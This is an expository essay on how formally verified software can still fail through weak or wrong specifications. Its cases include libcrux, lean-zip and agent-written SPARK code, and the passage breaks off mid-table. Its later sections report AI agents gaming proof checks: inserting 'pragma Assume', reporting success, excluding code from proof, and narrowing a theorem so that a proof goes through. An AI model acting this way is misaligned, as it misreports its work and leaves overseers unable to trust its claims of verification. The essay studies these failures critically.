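Symbolic Software argues that even if Cryspen had completed and checked all the proofs, the proofs would have shown the code correct against the wrong definition. For the decompression formula, this is almost certainly mistaken. When d is 1 and the input is 0, the code returns 0 but the specification requires 832. A proof that the two always agree would have to show that 0 equals 832, so a working checker should reject it. The developers would then have had to find out whether the code or the specification was wrong.

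This is an inference from the two formulas, not the result of an experiment on the module. Symbolic Software's later tests for *The Verification Facade* support it, because F* rejected code that violated its postcondition. The same reasoning applies to the missing conversion, because the code performed a step that its formal postcondition left out. It also applies to the lemma, because no sound prover can prove a false statement about 12-bit numbers.

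The fourth error is harder to classify. The ML-DSA proofs for Intel processors use a function that is supposed to multiply x by y, but its definition multiplies x by x. F* would not have detected the mistake, because the file hides the definition from the solver and instead describes the function as ordinary multiplication through *axioms*, statements that the prover accepts without proof. When x is 3 and y is 2, the definition gives 9, while the axiom about multiplying by powers of two gives 6.

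Symbolic Software points out that checking every obligation would not expose this contradiction. A proof that used only the axioms might still reach true conclusions, since the axioms describe what the processor does. But a prover can derive anything from contradictory statements, so the assumptions could not be trusted. Of the four errors, this one in the trusted computing base is the best example of false assurance from a checked proof, because it could survive full checking. Symbolic Software confirms that the running code multiplied correctly.

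In the abstract, Kobeissi places all four errors in "formally verified specification and proof code". But by the abstract's definition of the verification boundary, the first three were in unverified code, because nobody had checked the affected proofs. Cryspen's table listed those modules as verified. These three errors are therefore good evidence for Kobeissi's complaint that the company claimed more than it had checked, but they do little to show that a valid proof misleads people.

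If the proof had failed, someone could have changed the correct code to fit the incorrect specification. But Cryspen also runs libcrux against standard test vectors, which are inputs with known correct outputs, and such a change to decompression would probably have failed those tests.

HACL* seems to offer clearer examples of proving the wrong property. Bhargavan writes that in nine years of use, its developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs. Since the code had to change, it had presumably matched the faulty specifications, and the proofs had been valid. Bhargavan does not describe the errors or their consequences, and there may be others that nobody has found.

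### Five kinds of boundary failure

Kobeissi uses the term *verification theatre* for the gap between what a project claims to have verified and what it has actually verified. Outdated documentation or a default build setting can produce this gap, so the term does not imply an intention to deceive. Kobeissi sorts failures at the verification boundary into five types. The table lists them as Red Sky Alliance describes them, with examples from the two libraries.

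| Where the failure lies | Example |
|---|---|
| A processor instruction, or its substitute, behaves differently from the model in the proof | The faulty substitute code on some Arm processors |
| Code that calls a verified routine leaves out a check or mishandles an error | The nonce counter that could return to zero |
| A consistent specification leaves out something that users need | ECDSA signatures with two acceptable forms |
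| Code that joins verified routines together contains a mistake | The ML-DSA check that used the previous count |
| The specification or the proof is itself wrong | The constant 1664 in decompression |

Valid proofs of an incomplete property belong in the third row. In ECDSA, an older signature method, anyone who sees a valid signature (r, s) can calculate a second valid one, (r, n − s), without the secret key, where n is a fixed number. Bitcoin's rules accept only the smaller of the two values of s, because a second signature could change a transaction's identifier. A specification that accepts both signatures is incomplete for an application that treats each signature as unique.

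How serious this is depends on the application. Bitcoin's rule doesn't apply directly to libcrux's P-256 code, because Bitcoin uses a different elliptic curve. The disagreement resembles the one over whether IronFleet or the application should remove duplicate requests.

Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) reports a more serious gap in Bertie, another Cryspen project. Bertie implements TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, and researchers had verified cryptographic properties of its opening exchange of messages. Its client checked that the server held the key belonging to the certificate it presented, but did not check whose certificate it was, so an attacker could create a certificate and impersonate any website. Symbolic Software calls this verification theatre in its purest form. Cryspen describes Bertie as minimal and low-level, and such a library could reasonably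 leave certificate checks to the application if its users know they must add them.

Symbolic Software later introduced the term *verification facade* for real verification that covers less than it appears to. Under this distinction, *theatre* means claiming verification that nobody performed. The admitted lemma is theatre in this narrower sense, while a valid proof of an incomplete property is closer to a facade.

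### Cryspen's account

Bhargavan published Cryspen's statement on February 12, 2026, a week after the first version of Kobeissi's paper. Cryspen argues that bugs in projects like these have repeatedly turned up in unverified parts, such as wrappers and platform-specific code, while large verified components have stayed free of them. Nine of the thirteen vulnerabilities Kobeissi reported fit this pattern, as do most of the bugs in the three distributed systems. HACL* users had also reported faults in its unverified byte-order code well before the problem in Signal.

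The statement stresses that Cryspen's *libcrux* is young, pre-release and not fully verified. Its documentation asks people to contact the maintainers before using it in production. That is a fair warning to a developer choosing a library, but less of a defence for the byte-order bug, which affected Signal users, who had no reason to read it.

Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software responded the same day by citing the two ML-KEM specification errors and the false lemma. Whether these errors contradict Bhargavan's claim depends on what "verified code" means. The running code was correct in all three cases, but Cryspen had listed modules as verified even though its default build did not check their proofs.

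The statement therefore addresses only the first set of claims. Symbolic Software published the ML-DSA findings on February 17 and added the multiplication error two days later. On March 4, Cryspen fixed the two faults in the ML-DSA signature checker and credited their discoverer. On March 7, Symbolic Software raised its count of faults to sixteen, including some in Bertie and two other projects. Kobeissi's paper, which has a different scope, lists thirteen in its last revision, dated June 25.

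Symbolic Software also says that Cryspen closed its four proposed fixes, blocked it from submitting more, and then applied the fixes without credit. It says Cryspen had called the disclosures irresponsible. However, Cryspen's security advisory *GHSA 435G FCV3 8J26* names Kobeissi as the first to report the repeated step in key generation that one of the fixes removed. In August, VulnCheck's *libcrux before 0.0.6 Cryptographic Implementation Bug Fixes* (2026) listed that fault and several others in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

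Both sides have something to gain. Symbolic Software sells cryptographic audits, and in May 2026 it released a competitor to hpke-rs. Bhargavan was Cryspen's chief research scientist and, according to Symbolic Software, wrote the specification file with the two ML-KEM errors. Anyone can check the arithmetic in the decompression formula without trusting either side, but claims about motives and severity need more caution.

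The company names in this dispute can be confusing. Symbolic Software's revised posts attribute the February statement to "CE Labs", a company that did not yet exist. Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026) introduced it as a spin-off for cryptographic engineering on June 25, the same day as the last revision of Kobeissi's paper. Cryspen has since renamed itself pereq. None of the later posts on its blog has a title announcing a reply to the specification errors, though the company has continued to work on verification. Cryspen's *hax 0.4* (2026) describes a new way of translating Rust into the proof language Lean that bypasses the older translation engine. A copy of Signal's ratchet code at remotebranch.eu includes a February 20 change that removes some admitted parts from the ratchet's proofs, co-written by a Cryspen employee.

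### The same gaps at Amazon

Kobeissi compares Cryspen's libraries with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library, AWS-LC. Both projects have the same types of failure, but Kobeissi finds that they manage them differently. According to Red Sky Alliance's summary, Amazon states that its proofs cover only parts of the library. It checks proofs automatically whenever the code changes and keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified on which platform. So a false lemma in a module that Amazon lists as verified would have to pass a checker that actually runs on that module.

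Amazon's library still contains code with limited proofs. In March 2026 it adopted mlkem-native, an ML-KEM implementation. According to bshastry, a developer who compared five ML-KEM libraries, the proofs for mlkem-native's C code cover memory and type safety, while those for its assembly code also cover whether it computes the right result. A wrong rounding constant in the C code could satisfy the safety proofs, so other tests would have to catch it. The project publishes a document on the scope, assumptions and risks of its proofs, and asks readers to report any risks it has missed. In April, the ICMC talk *Understanding Formal Verification* (2026) used the project as a case study of a verification approach that had failed to catch a problem.

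Kobeissi proposes a four-step audit that needs only a text editor and command-line tools, as Red Sky Alliance describes it:

1. Find the code that the proofs exclude and the modules that the build admits.
2. Compare the formal specification with the published standard, especially constants, conversion steps and numerical bounds.
3. Confirm that the proof obligations reach the solver.
4. Compare the public claims with what the build actually checks.

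For libcrux, the third step would have revealed that nobody was checking the proofs affected by the two ML-KEM specification errors and the false lemma. It would not have found the faulty definition of multiplication, because that definition was an axiom, and axioms create no proof obligations for a solver to check. Someone would have had to read the definition and notice that y was missing.

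## Software written and proved by AI agents

Formal proof used to take too much work for most software. The team behind the seL4 kernel spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation, according to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026). In 2026, AI agents (models that work through long tasks by running tools and reacting to the results) began writing whole programs together with their proofs. Two examples are lean-zip, a compression library, and a collection of security software that Philipp supervised. In both projects, the agents also wrote at least part of the specification, so the same model could misunderstand the requirement and then prove that its code matched the misunderstanding.

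### A round trip that need not compress anything

zlib is a C library that a great many programs use to compress data. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the Lean FRO, which develops the proof language Lean, had Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude rewrite it in Lean. As de Moura explains in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Claude first wrote a readable version of the compression format, which passed zlib's existing tests, and then proved theorems about it. CC (2026), in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*, counts about 660 working sessions and 653 accepted changes in two months.

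The main theorem covers every compression level and every file x smaller than 2^30 bytes, which is about a gigabyte:

decompress(compress(x, level)) = x

Compressing a file and then decompressing it therefore gives back exactly the original.

Taken alone, the theorem is a weak specification because functions that compress nothing can satisfy it. If `compress` and `decompress` both return their input unchanged, then `decompress(compress(x, level))` is `x` for every file. The theorem also holds if both functions reverse the order of the bytes.

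The specification does rule out losing data. If two different files compressed to the same result at the same level, decompression would have to return both of them, which is impossible. But simply requiring the output to be smaller than the input would not fix the specification, because a lossless compressor cannot shrink every file. There are 2^n files of n bits and only 2^n − 1 shorter ones.

The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip has compressed, but people use zlib to open files from other software. A fuller specification would require the decompressor to return, for every valid compressed file, the output prescribed by the published standard for DEFLATE, the compression method inside zlib. A decompressor that returned its input unchanged would not meet this requirement.

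De Moura reports two further round-trip theorems, one for raw DEFLATE and one for gzip, a related file format, and both have the same gap. In the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Gopinathan reports that the project also has proofs about a checksum and about Huffman codes, which give common symbols shorter codes. Neither account mentions a theorem that the decompressor follows the DEFLATE standard.

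zlib's old test suite fills much of this gap, because a decompressor that returned its input unchanged would fail the first test that opened a real compressed file. De Moura writes that passing the suite confirmed that the two versions behave the same way. That is too strong for a finite set of tests, but the tests are still better evidence than the round-trip theorem that lean-zip can read ordinary zlib files.

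De Moura also writes that, unlike tests, "a proof cannot be gamed", and gives the example of an AI-written C compiler whose hard-coded values satisfied its test suite. A program must satisfy the theorem to pass a sound proof checker, but it can satisfy a weak theorem in a useless way, just as the compiler satisfied its tests.

The one-gigabyte limit exists because Claude narrowed the specification to finish its proof. The proof relied on "fuel", a counter that limits how many steps a function may take, and Claude chose a limit large enough for the proof to go through. De Moura calls the one-gigabyte limit an artifact that a human engineer would probably have removed. It did no harm, since it is visible in the theorem, and a later version that CC quotes lets the caller choose the maximum size.

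### A richer specification that still allows a wrong table

lean-zip inspired ImperialViolet to write a decompressor in Lean for Zstandard, a newer format, and to specify one part of it in much more detail. The decompressor works from a table of numbered states. Each state gives a symbol to output, a number of bits to read, and a base number to add to those bits to get the next state. Common symbols have more states than rare ones. In ImperialViolet's example with 16 states, symbol B has five, and symbol D has only one.

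The theorem applies whenever the table-building function returns a table. It then guarantees that:

1. the table has the right number of states;
2. each symbol has the right number of them;
3. no state leads outside the table;
4. for each symbol in use and each possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there.

ImperialViolet reports that several language models can prove this in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 subscription's monthly quota. An empty table fails the first condition, so a lazy solution is harder to find here than for the round trip.

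A faulty function can still satisfy the theorem. One that never returns a table does so, because the theorem applies only when the function returns one. Shuffling the rows of a correct table also leaves all four conditions true. For example, swapping states 0 and 3 in the 16-state example changes neither the number of states per symbol nor where each row leads, but the decompressor would output the wrong symbols for a real file. The Zstandard standard fixes the order of the rows and includes three sample tables. ImperialViolet used those samples as tests, which would catch both faults.

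### 106 million attempts to break lean-zip

Gopinathan gave a Claude agent a copy of lean-zip to test, with the theorems and documentation removed so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers against six parts of the library for about 19 hours. In 105,823,818 executions, it found four inputs that crashed the program, but no memory faults in the application code written in Lean.

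One of the faults it found was in the ZIP archive reader, which no theorem covered. An archive lists the compressed size of each file it contains, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the figure against the real size of the archive. A 156-byte archive that listed a compressed size of several exabytes therefore made the program run out of memory and crash. An attacker could use this flaw for a denial-of-service attack.

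The same unchecked number exposed a worse fault in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, with the extra 24 for its own records. Sums on a 64-bit computer wrap round at 2^64, so an archive that claimed a size of 2^64 − 1 produced this result:

24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23, which wraps to 23

The runtime reserved 23 bytes and then allowed the program to read far more than that into the space, overwriting whatever came next in memory. This is a heap buffer overflow, which attackers can sometimes use to take control of a program. A release on April 14 fixed it (Lean, 2026). Oversized requests now produce an out-of-memory error, which protects the memory but does not replace a size check in the archive code.

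More faults in Lean's trusted computing base have turned up since. In September, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean displaying a nonsensical proof of the theorem as checked. The fault was in a low-level function that cuts up strings, not in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step of a proof. Someone who relied on the tick marks on the screen would still have been misled.

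The clean result for the application code is impressive, but it is little evidence of whether lean-zip's specification was any good. The round-trip theorem does not cover memory. Lean itself prevents most memory faults, and the Claude agent credits Lean's type system in an assessment that Gopinathan quotes. The fuzzing also tested mainly for crashes and memory errors, so it would have found nothing wrong with a compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged.

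### Whether the headline was fair

A commenter called ctmnt objected to Gopinathan's title on the discussion site Hacker News, where bumbledraven (2026) had posted the article, pointing out that Gopinathan had found no errors in the proved code. That is correct, and the article says so too. No theorem about lean-zip turned out to be false, although the title could easily suggest otherwise.

The title makes more sense as a reply to the publicity. Gopinathan summarises the announcement as promising that lean-zip is entirely free of implementation bugs. A 156-byte file that crashes the program disproves that promise, and the theorems never supported it. Anyone who believed the promise had unwarranted confidence in lean-zip, though nobody has measured how many people did.

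Weissenbacher (2026) argued on social media that the denial of service was a validation problem, not a verification problem, because the specification was missing. John Regehr, a computer scientist known for testing compilers, replied that splitting hairs between the two was not very helpful. Regehr is right for users, since their program crashes either way, but the distinction matters for judging proofs. The archive code had no specification that could have been wrong, so its failure is evidence about the danger of unproved code.

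### CompCert and six CPU-years of testing

Regehr's view comes from experience with CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the programs it produces behave like their source code. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen, Regehr and colleagues tested CompCert and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler's program printed a different answer from the others, that compiler was probably wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs in three years, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

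Six such bugs in CompCert were in the front end, the part that reads the source code, which the proof did not cover. One affected a test of whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. The result should always be true, but the compiled program gave false. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to cover conversions of this kind.

Two more bugs were in the specification. CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor left out the limit on the size of a number inside one instruction. The instruction holds a signed 16-bit number, from −32,768 to 32,767, but CompCert produced −44,432. The proof was valid for a processor without that limit. The assembler, a separate program that turns instructions into machine code, caught the error.

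After about six CPU-years of testing with Csmith, Yang and colleagues had found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, although they found bugs in those stages of every other compiler they tested. This is better evidence for proof than the lean-zip experiment, because Csmith compares outputs and so can catch a program that runs without crashing but gives wrong answers. In *Trust, But Verify*, Regehr still concludes that code for practical use needs an independent check as well as a proof.

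### Forty-nine thousand proof obligations

Philipp's collection is much broader than lean-zip. It includes encryption and signature schemes, software for VPNs and secure web connections, a messaging client, and an implementation of SSH, the protocol people use to log in to remote computers. The agents wrote it in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada designed for proof, and a tool called GNATprove checked it. Philipp used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at first and then Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money, and saw no change in quality. The human supervisor gave general directions and reviewed the work, but wrote no code, contracts or proof steps for the agents. (SPARK programmers call preconditions and postconditions contracts.)

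GNATprove proved all 49,280 proof obligations. Of these, 5,039 came from code and contracts that a person wrote for a hash map, a structure for looking up data. The other 44,241 came from the agents' work.

Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less work than writing and proving comparable software by hand. The estimate rests on one case, the encryption scheme FrodoKEM. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, for a comparable version, while supervising the agent took about six hours, which gives the upper figure of 40. Philipp puts the lower figure at 20 to allow for time spent on review and on writing instructions for the agent. Philipp describes the comparison as merely illustrative, and both versions were proved only to be free of run-time errors.

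That limit applies to most of the collection, as Philipp's own breakdown makes clear.

| Software | What GNATprove proved | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | Correct results for SHA-2, SHA-3, AES and X25519; mostly just no run-time errors for the rest | 34,820 |
| TLS 1.3 and messaging client | No run-time errors | 3,496 |
| Certificate authority | Correct parsing; otherwise no run-time errors | 2,696 |
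| IKEv2, for VPNs | No run-time errors | 2,039 |
| SSH | No run-time errors | 1,190 |
| Hash map (human-written) | Correct results | 5,039 |

A program free of run-time errors never reads outside an array, uses a variable before giving it a value, or lets a number overflow. These guarantees are valuable in security software. Heartbleed, the flaw in the OpenSSL library that exposed private data from millions of users, was a read beyond the end of a buffer, and de Moura notes that it survived two years of code review. But an encryption routine could be free of run-time errors and still output the message unencrypted.

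The number of obligations is therefore a poor measure of assurance. A proof that an array index is in range counts as one obligation, and a proof that a routine multiplies correctly might also count as just one. None of the collection's protocol software has a proof that it follows its protocol or is secure.

One signature scheme in the library, LMS, has a round-trip proof like lean-zip's. GNATprove proved that the verifier accepts a signature made with a newly generated key. A verifier that accepted every signature, including forgeries, would also satisfy this property. Philipp's other evidence that LMS works comes from published test vectors and comparisons with reference implementations.

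### Two swapped fields

When two computers connect over SSH, they agree on a shared secret K and calculate H, a hash that depends on the messages they have exchanged. They then derive several keys from the same secret by adding a different letter, X, for each one. If ∥ means joining values end to end, the standard requires:

key = HASH(K ∥ H ∥ X ∥ session_id)

The agent's code instead calculated:

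key = HASH(K ∥ X ∥ H ∥ session_id)

Hashing the same values in a different order gives an unrelated result, so the agent's program had the wrong keys. GNATprove still discharged every obligation because none concerned the order of the fields. The opening handshake also succeeded, because the key exchange and the server's signature depend on H and not on the derived keys. Philipp discovered the problem by connecting the program to OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation. The first encrypted packet failed because the two sides had different keys.

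If the agent had written both ends of the connection and made the same mistake in each, the two programs would still have worked together. Someone could even have written a valid proof that one end always decrypts what the other encrypts. lean-zip's theorem has the same limitation, because a round trip checks two pieces of code against each other and cannot detect a mistake they share.

The other defect was in FrodoKEM, which spreads a secret message over 64 numbers. The smallest version has a 128-bit message, so it stores two bits in each number. The larger versions have 192-bit and 256-bit messages and need three and four bits per number, but the agent's code always stored two. The code still passed every run-time-error obligation and the official test vectors for the smallest version. Philipp found the defect only when he ran the vectors for the larger versions.

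Philipp presents FrodoKEM as a correct proof of a wrong specification. More precisely, the specification was incomplete, because no obligation required the encoder to store the right number of bits. The SSH specification was also incomplete. Both therefore had valid, fully checked proofs of a mis-specified property, unlike most of the failures in IronFleet, Verdi, Chapar and libcrux. These two proofs probably misled nobody for long, because Philipp also put the collection through 1,600 tests and trials against other people's software.

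### When the prover also writes the specification

Agents have an incentive to get the proof tool to accept their work, and they can do this without proving anything useful. In the first version of ML-KEM, an agent could not prove some of the required statements, so it used `pragma Assume`, which makes GNATprove accept a statement without proof, and then reported success. Philipp's review caught these unproved assumptions, the same kind of gap as in libcrux's build, and a new rule banned the practice.

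The agent then began using another setting, `SPARK_Mode => Off`, to exclude code from proof in many places. Banning the setting entirely would not work, because code that handles network connections legitimately needs it. Philipp therefore relies on written instructions and human review to prevent misuse.

Anyone can find both tricks by searching the source code for the two commands. An agent that writes its own contracts can also weaken them, which is much harder to spot. It could delete a difficult postcondition, or add a precondition that rules out awkward inputs, as Claude did when it limited lean-zip's theorem to files under a gigabyte. GNATprove would then report a complete proof with nothing assumed or excluded. To notice the problem, a reviewer would have to know what the contract should have required.

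The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British funding body, sums up the appeal of AI-written proofs as "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", which Donaldson (2026) quotes approvingly. This is true of the proof, because a checker can reject a wrong proof even from a completely unreliable model, so the model's mistakes only waste time. But Donaldson advises special care before letting AI write the specification as well. The model's understanding of the requirement must be either trusted or checked separately.

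Tests written by the same agent as the code are a poor independent check. If an agent mistakenly puts X before H in its SSH code, it will probably use the same order in the test's expected answer. Philipp acknowledges this risk and did not audit the generated tests. The official test vectors and the connection to OpenSSH were more useful because other people had interpreted the standard independently.

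Testing a program by connecting it to another can also miss faulty checks, because correctly working programs rarely send forged signatures or malformed messages. A signature check that accepted everything would still work with them. The ML-DSA check in libcrux that never rejected anything could have passed this kind of test for years.

Philipp suggests having several agents write the same software independently and comparing the results. Engineers call this N-version programming, and it used to be too expensive for most projects. Independent authors can still make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson found in an experiment with human programmers. Yang and colleagues cite that result, but say they never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result for a Csmith program. They think this is because different compilers use very different internal representations of programs.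 Copies of one model have much more in common than two compiler teams do, so their agreement should count as weaker evidence that the software is correct. Philipp points out that, with cheap agents, researchers could at least measure how often the agents make the same mistakes.

### What remains when proofs are cheap

Suppose c is the expected harm from code that does not meet its specification, s is the harm from specifications that do not match the requirement, and t is the harm from unproved code and the rest of the trusted computing base. The specification's share of the risk is:

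s / (c + s + t)

Proofs that are easier to produce reduce c. Take invented figures of 80 for c, 5 for s and 15 for t. The specification accounts for 5% of the risk before anyone proves the code correct. If proof then eliminates c, that share rises to 5 / 20, or 25%, but the total risk falls by 80%. Successful verification should therefore increase the share of risk that comes from specification errors, so a growing share does not show that proofs have made software more dangerous.

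Making proofs easier to produce also risks increasing s. De Moura argues that trying to prove a theorem exposes wrong assumptions, because the proof gets stuck on them. An attempted proof would probably have exposed the wrong rounding constant in libcrux's specification. But this works only when the specification conflicts with the code or with itself. If the specification omits a requirement, such as the order of the SSH fields, the proof has no obligation to get stuck on.

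A stuck proof also helps only if someone responds to it well. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, observes that a team with an unproved obligation can either prove it or weaken the specification, and is usually working to a deadline. People who write proofs by hand spend months with the specification and learn where it is awkward. An agent can get through the same difficulties in 20 minutes, perhaps by changing the theorem, and the team may never learn of the problem.

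People may also review less of what agents produce. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) describes a team at the security company StrongDM that lets agents write, test and ship its software without human code review. The engineers write specifications and choose test scenarios. CC cites an estimate that 95% to 99% of a body of formal proofs needs no human review, which would make reviewing it 20 to 100 times more efficient. That calculation treats every line as equally hard to review, but the remaining 1% to 5% is largely definitions and theorem statements, where one missing condition can matter more than thousands of lines of proof.

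Philipp's main proposal is that standards bodies publish their standards as formal specifications that proof tools can read. The agent would then have to prove its SSH code against someone else's statement of the field order, and GNATprove would have been unable to prove the code with the swapped fields. An official specification could still contain errors, but many more people would use it and might find them.

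This would help most with software that already has a precise standard. Donaldson's own project, Keystone, targets the software that runs large language models because a model's next output is a well-defined mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text. Most programs have no such definition. The messaging client in Philipp's collection, for example, had to have an interface that feels smooth and looks acceptable, and Philipp could not express either requirement as a proof obligation.

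## How often verified code has a specification that is too weak

The failures described so far show that valid proofs of incomplete specifications occur, but not how often, because people seldom write about specifications that turned out to be adequate. Some researchers have checked specifications in bulk, but mostly for small benchmark programs, many of them written by language models, so the resulting rates are limited evidence about software in use.

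### Two programs that meet one contract

A machine can check whether a specification is weak, meaning that it permits more than one output for some allowed input. Silva and colleagues built a tool called DafnyCert that does this for Dafny, the verification language used for IronFleet. It starts from a method that already verifies, with precondition P and postcondition Q, and proceeds in three steps:

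1. DafnyCert writes a short program that calls the method twice on the same allowed input and asserts that the two results are equal. When Dafny checks a call, it uses only the method's contract (P and Q) and ignores the code inside. A proof of the assertion therefore means that the contract allows only one output per input, and it certifies the specification as strong.
2. If Dafny cannot prove the assertion, DafnyCert alters the method's code in small ways, for example by adding 1 to an expression or replacing the whole body with default values. It verifies each altered version against the unchanged contract and keeps those that pass.
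3. It runs the original and the surviving versions on up to 200 allowed inputs. If a survivor gives a different result on one of them, that survivor and that input together certify the specification as weak.

In symbols, the first step tries to prove this for every allowed x and all outputs y₁ and y₂:

Q(x, y₁) and Q(x, y₂) ⟹ y₁ = y₂

The second step works like IronFleet's negative testing. With that method, many altered programs still verify because they compute the same result in a different way. The third step removes this problem.

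One method in the sample calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. Its postcondition says only that the result is at least 0. For a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with a maximum step of 1, the original method correctly returns 462, one new rung for each height from 1 to 462. DafnyCert replaced the method with one that always returns 0, and Dafny accepted the replacement because 0 satisfies the postcondition. VeriEquivBench, the benchmark that the method came from, had labelled this specification strong.

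Anyone can recheck a certificate with Dafny and a validator that rejects unproved assumptions, so it doesn't matter who or what produced the certificate. DafnyCert certified 3,570 of 3,910 methods by itself. Silva and colleagues completed four of the others by hand and used an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 to complete the remaining 336 for about $90.

### What the labels were worth

Of the 3,910 specifications, 3,323 (85%) were weak and 587 were strong. The 85% figure is not an estimate for verified code in general, because 3,692 of the methods came from VeriEquivBench. VeriEquivBench used a language model to write both a "strong" and a "weak" specification for each of many problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming.

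A more useful figure is how often a label was wrong. VeriEquivBench labels whole files, so the fair comparison uses only files with a single method. The other benchmark, Dafny-Synthesis, also consists of programs written by models, but people judged each specification against the task. (The denominators for Dafny-Synthesis below follow from the counts that Silva and colleagues give.)

| Benchmark | Source of the labels | Labelled strong, certified weak | Labelled weak, certified strong |
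|---|---|---|---|
| VeriEquivBench, single-method files | Language model | 252 of 359 (70.2%) | 88 of 1,175 (7.5%) |
| Dafny-Synthesis | People | 19 of 185 (10.3%) | 1 of 33 (3.0%) |

A VeriEquivBench specification labelled strong had a 70.2% chance of being weak, and one labelled weak had a 92.5% chance, so the label was a poor guide to a specification's strength. Silva and colleagues read ten of the cases labelled weak but certified strong, and found that the labels reflected which step had produced each specification. The model had first translated each problem directly into a specification, which was labelled strong whether or not any code could be verified against it. It then wrote verified code, and the specification of that code was labelled weak. In five of the ten cases, the counterpart labelled strong had no postcondition.

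The 70.2% therefore mainly describes a benchmark's labels and is not an estimate for verified programs in general. The methods are short and self-contained, and Silva and colleagues say that they are not industrial code. Selection probably also raised the rate, because the researchers had to exclude 2,612 methods that Dafny could not verify, and code is easier to verify against a weak specification than a strong one. Some of the 252 may be harmless, because a task that accepts several answers should have a weak specification.

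The ladder method passed the verifier, so the result undermines the inference people might make that a deployed system's specification must require something substantial because its code passed. The human labels are in a way more worrying, because the labelers were looking for this kind of fault and still missed it in about one case in ten.

There is much less evidence for code closer to real projects. The ten errors that IronSpec found in six systems show that specifications written by experts also have gaps, but not what proportion of them do. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) tested 794 Dafny files, 51 of them from an Amazon encryption toolkit and a Dafny model of the Ethereum virtual machine. The tool made 118,458 altered programs. On average, a file's specifications rejected 82% of the altered versions, but 30,459 versions survived in total, including 11,035 in methods with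 postconditions.

Someone then has to find out why each one survived. Amaral and colleagues checked 284 survivors from 24 randomly chosen files, which took one person eight hours. At that pace, checking all 11,035 survivors would take about 310 hours. Of the 284, 157 behaved like the original program, and they could not decide about another 50. The remaining 77 exposed five weak specifications, each in a different file. Models had written four of the five programs. One program was meant to return the elements that two arrays have in common. Its specification required every returned element to be in both arrays, but did not require every shared element to be returned, so an empty list satisfied it, as with the sorting routine at the start. Five files in 24 is a high rate for such a small sample, but a random 24 would contain only one or two files from the industrial projects.

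### Models asked to write the specification

*Verus-SpecGym* made writing the specification the main task, which it had not been for the models that wrote these programs. It gave six models 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and asked for a precondition and a postcondition in Verus, a verifier for the language Rust.

The researchers tested each specification by compiling it into a program that accepts or rejects a given input and output, then running that program on data from the contests. Some of the data came from "hacks", which are inputs that competitors devise to break each other's programs after those programs have passed the official tests. When a hack makes a program print a wrong answer, a good postcondition must reject that answer.

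A simple example from the paper is finding the first position of a number in a sorted list. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the first 20 is at position 1, counting from zero. If the postcondition requires only that the returned position contains 20, it also accepts position 3.

Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because much of what they wrote did not compile. Developers have since released stronger models, so the scores are out of date, but the kinds of error are still informative.

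The specifications had three main kinds of fault. Some left out an assumption about the input, such as that the list is sorted, and others rejected correct answers. Both faults tend to show up when someone tries to prove that correct code meets the specification. The third kind accepted wrong answers, and a proof against such a specification would succeed without any warning. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote specifications that accepted all the valid inputs and correct answers for 76.6% of problems. Only 57.8% also rejected all the invalid inputs and wrong answers, so its specification was too permissive for nearly a fifth of the problems.

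GPT-5.3-Codex wrote wrong specifications for 187 problems that have a single correct answer for each input, but it solved 153 of them in ordinary Python. Most of these failures therefore did not come from misunderstanding the problem. Writing down what counts as a right answer seems to be a separate skill from finding one. For these problems, the tested Python program would have been the safer product.

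Asking a model to review the specification caught only some of the errors. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged 191 of its own specifications that compiled but were wrong, it approved 49 (25.7%). Tests against contest data showed that all 49 were wrong. The measured success rate fell as the researchers added more tests, so some of the specifications that passed are probably wrong too.

### Patches that pass every test

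Wrong programs can also pass tests, and *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on real software. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects, each with the developers' own fix and a set of hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 read each report and the code, then wrote a patch.

The patches passed the hidden tests on 425 of the 500 tasks. An auditing agent then searched for inputs on which a passing patch was wrong. A finding counted only if a new test failed on the model's patch and passed on the developers' fix. The audit overturned 134 patches, leaving 291. Ma and colleagues report that it overturned 26.8% of the patches that had passed every test, but 134 is 26.8% of all 500 tasks and 31.5% of the 425 passing patches.

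This number calls for some caution because the audit treats the developers' fix as correct, although it is supposed to discard differences that the task leaves open. The results tables also list the audit of the unaided patches as complete, but one passage in the appendix says that nobody has run it. The same passage reports that a similar audit of another set of patches overturned 122 of 421 (29.0%), so an effect of this size is at least plausible.

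Ma and colleagues then gave the model a specification to work from. The formal figures below are averages over three verifiers.

| What the model worked from | Passed hidden tests | Passed the further check as well | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
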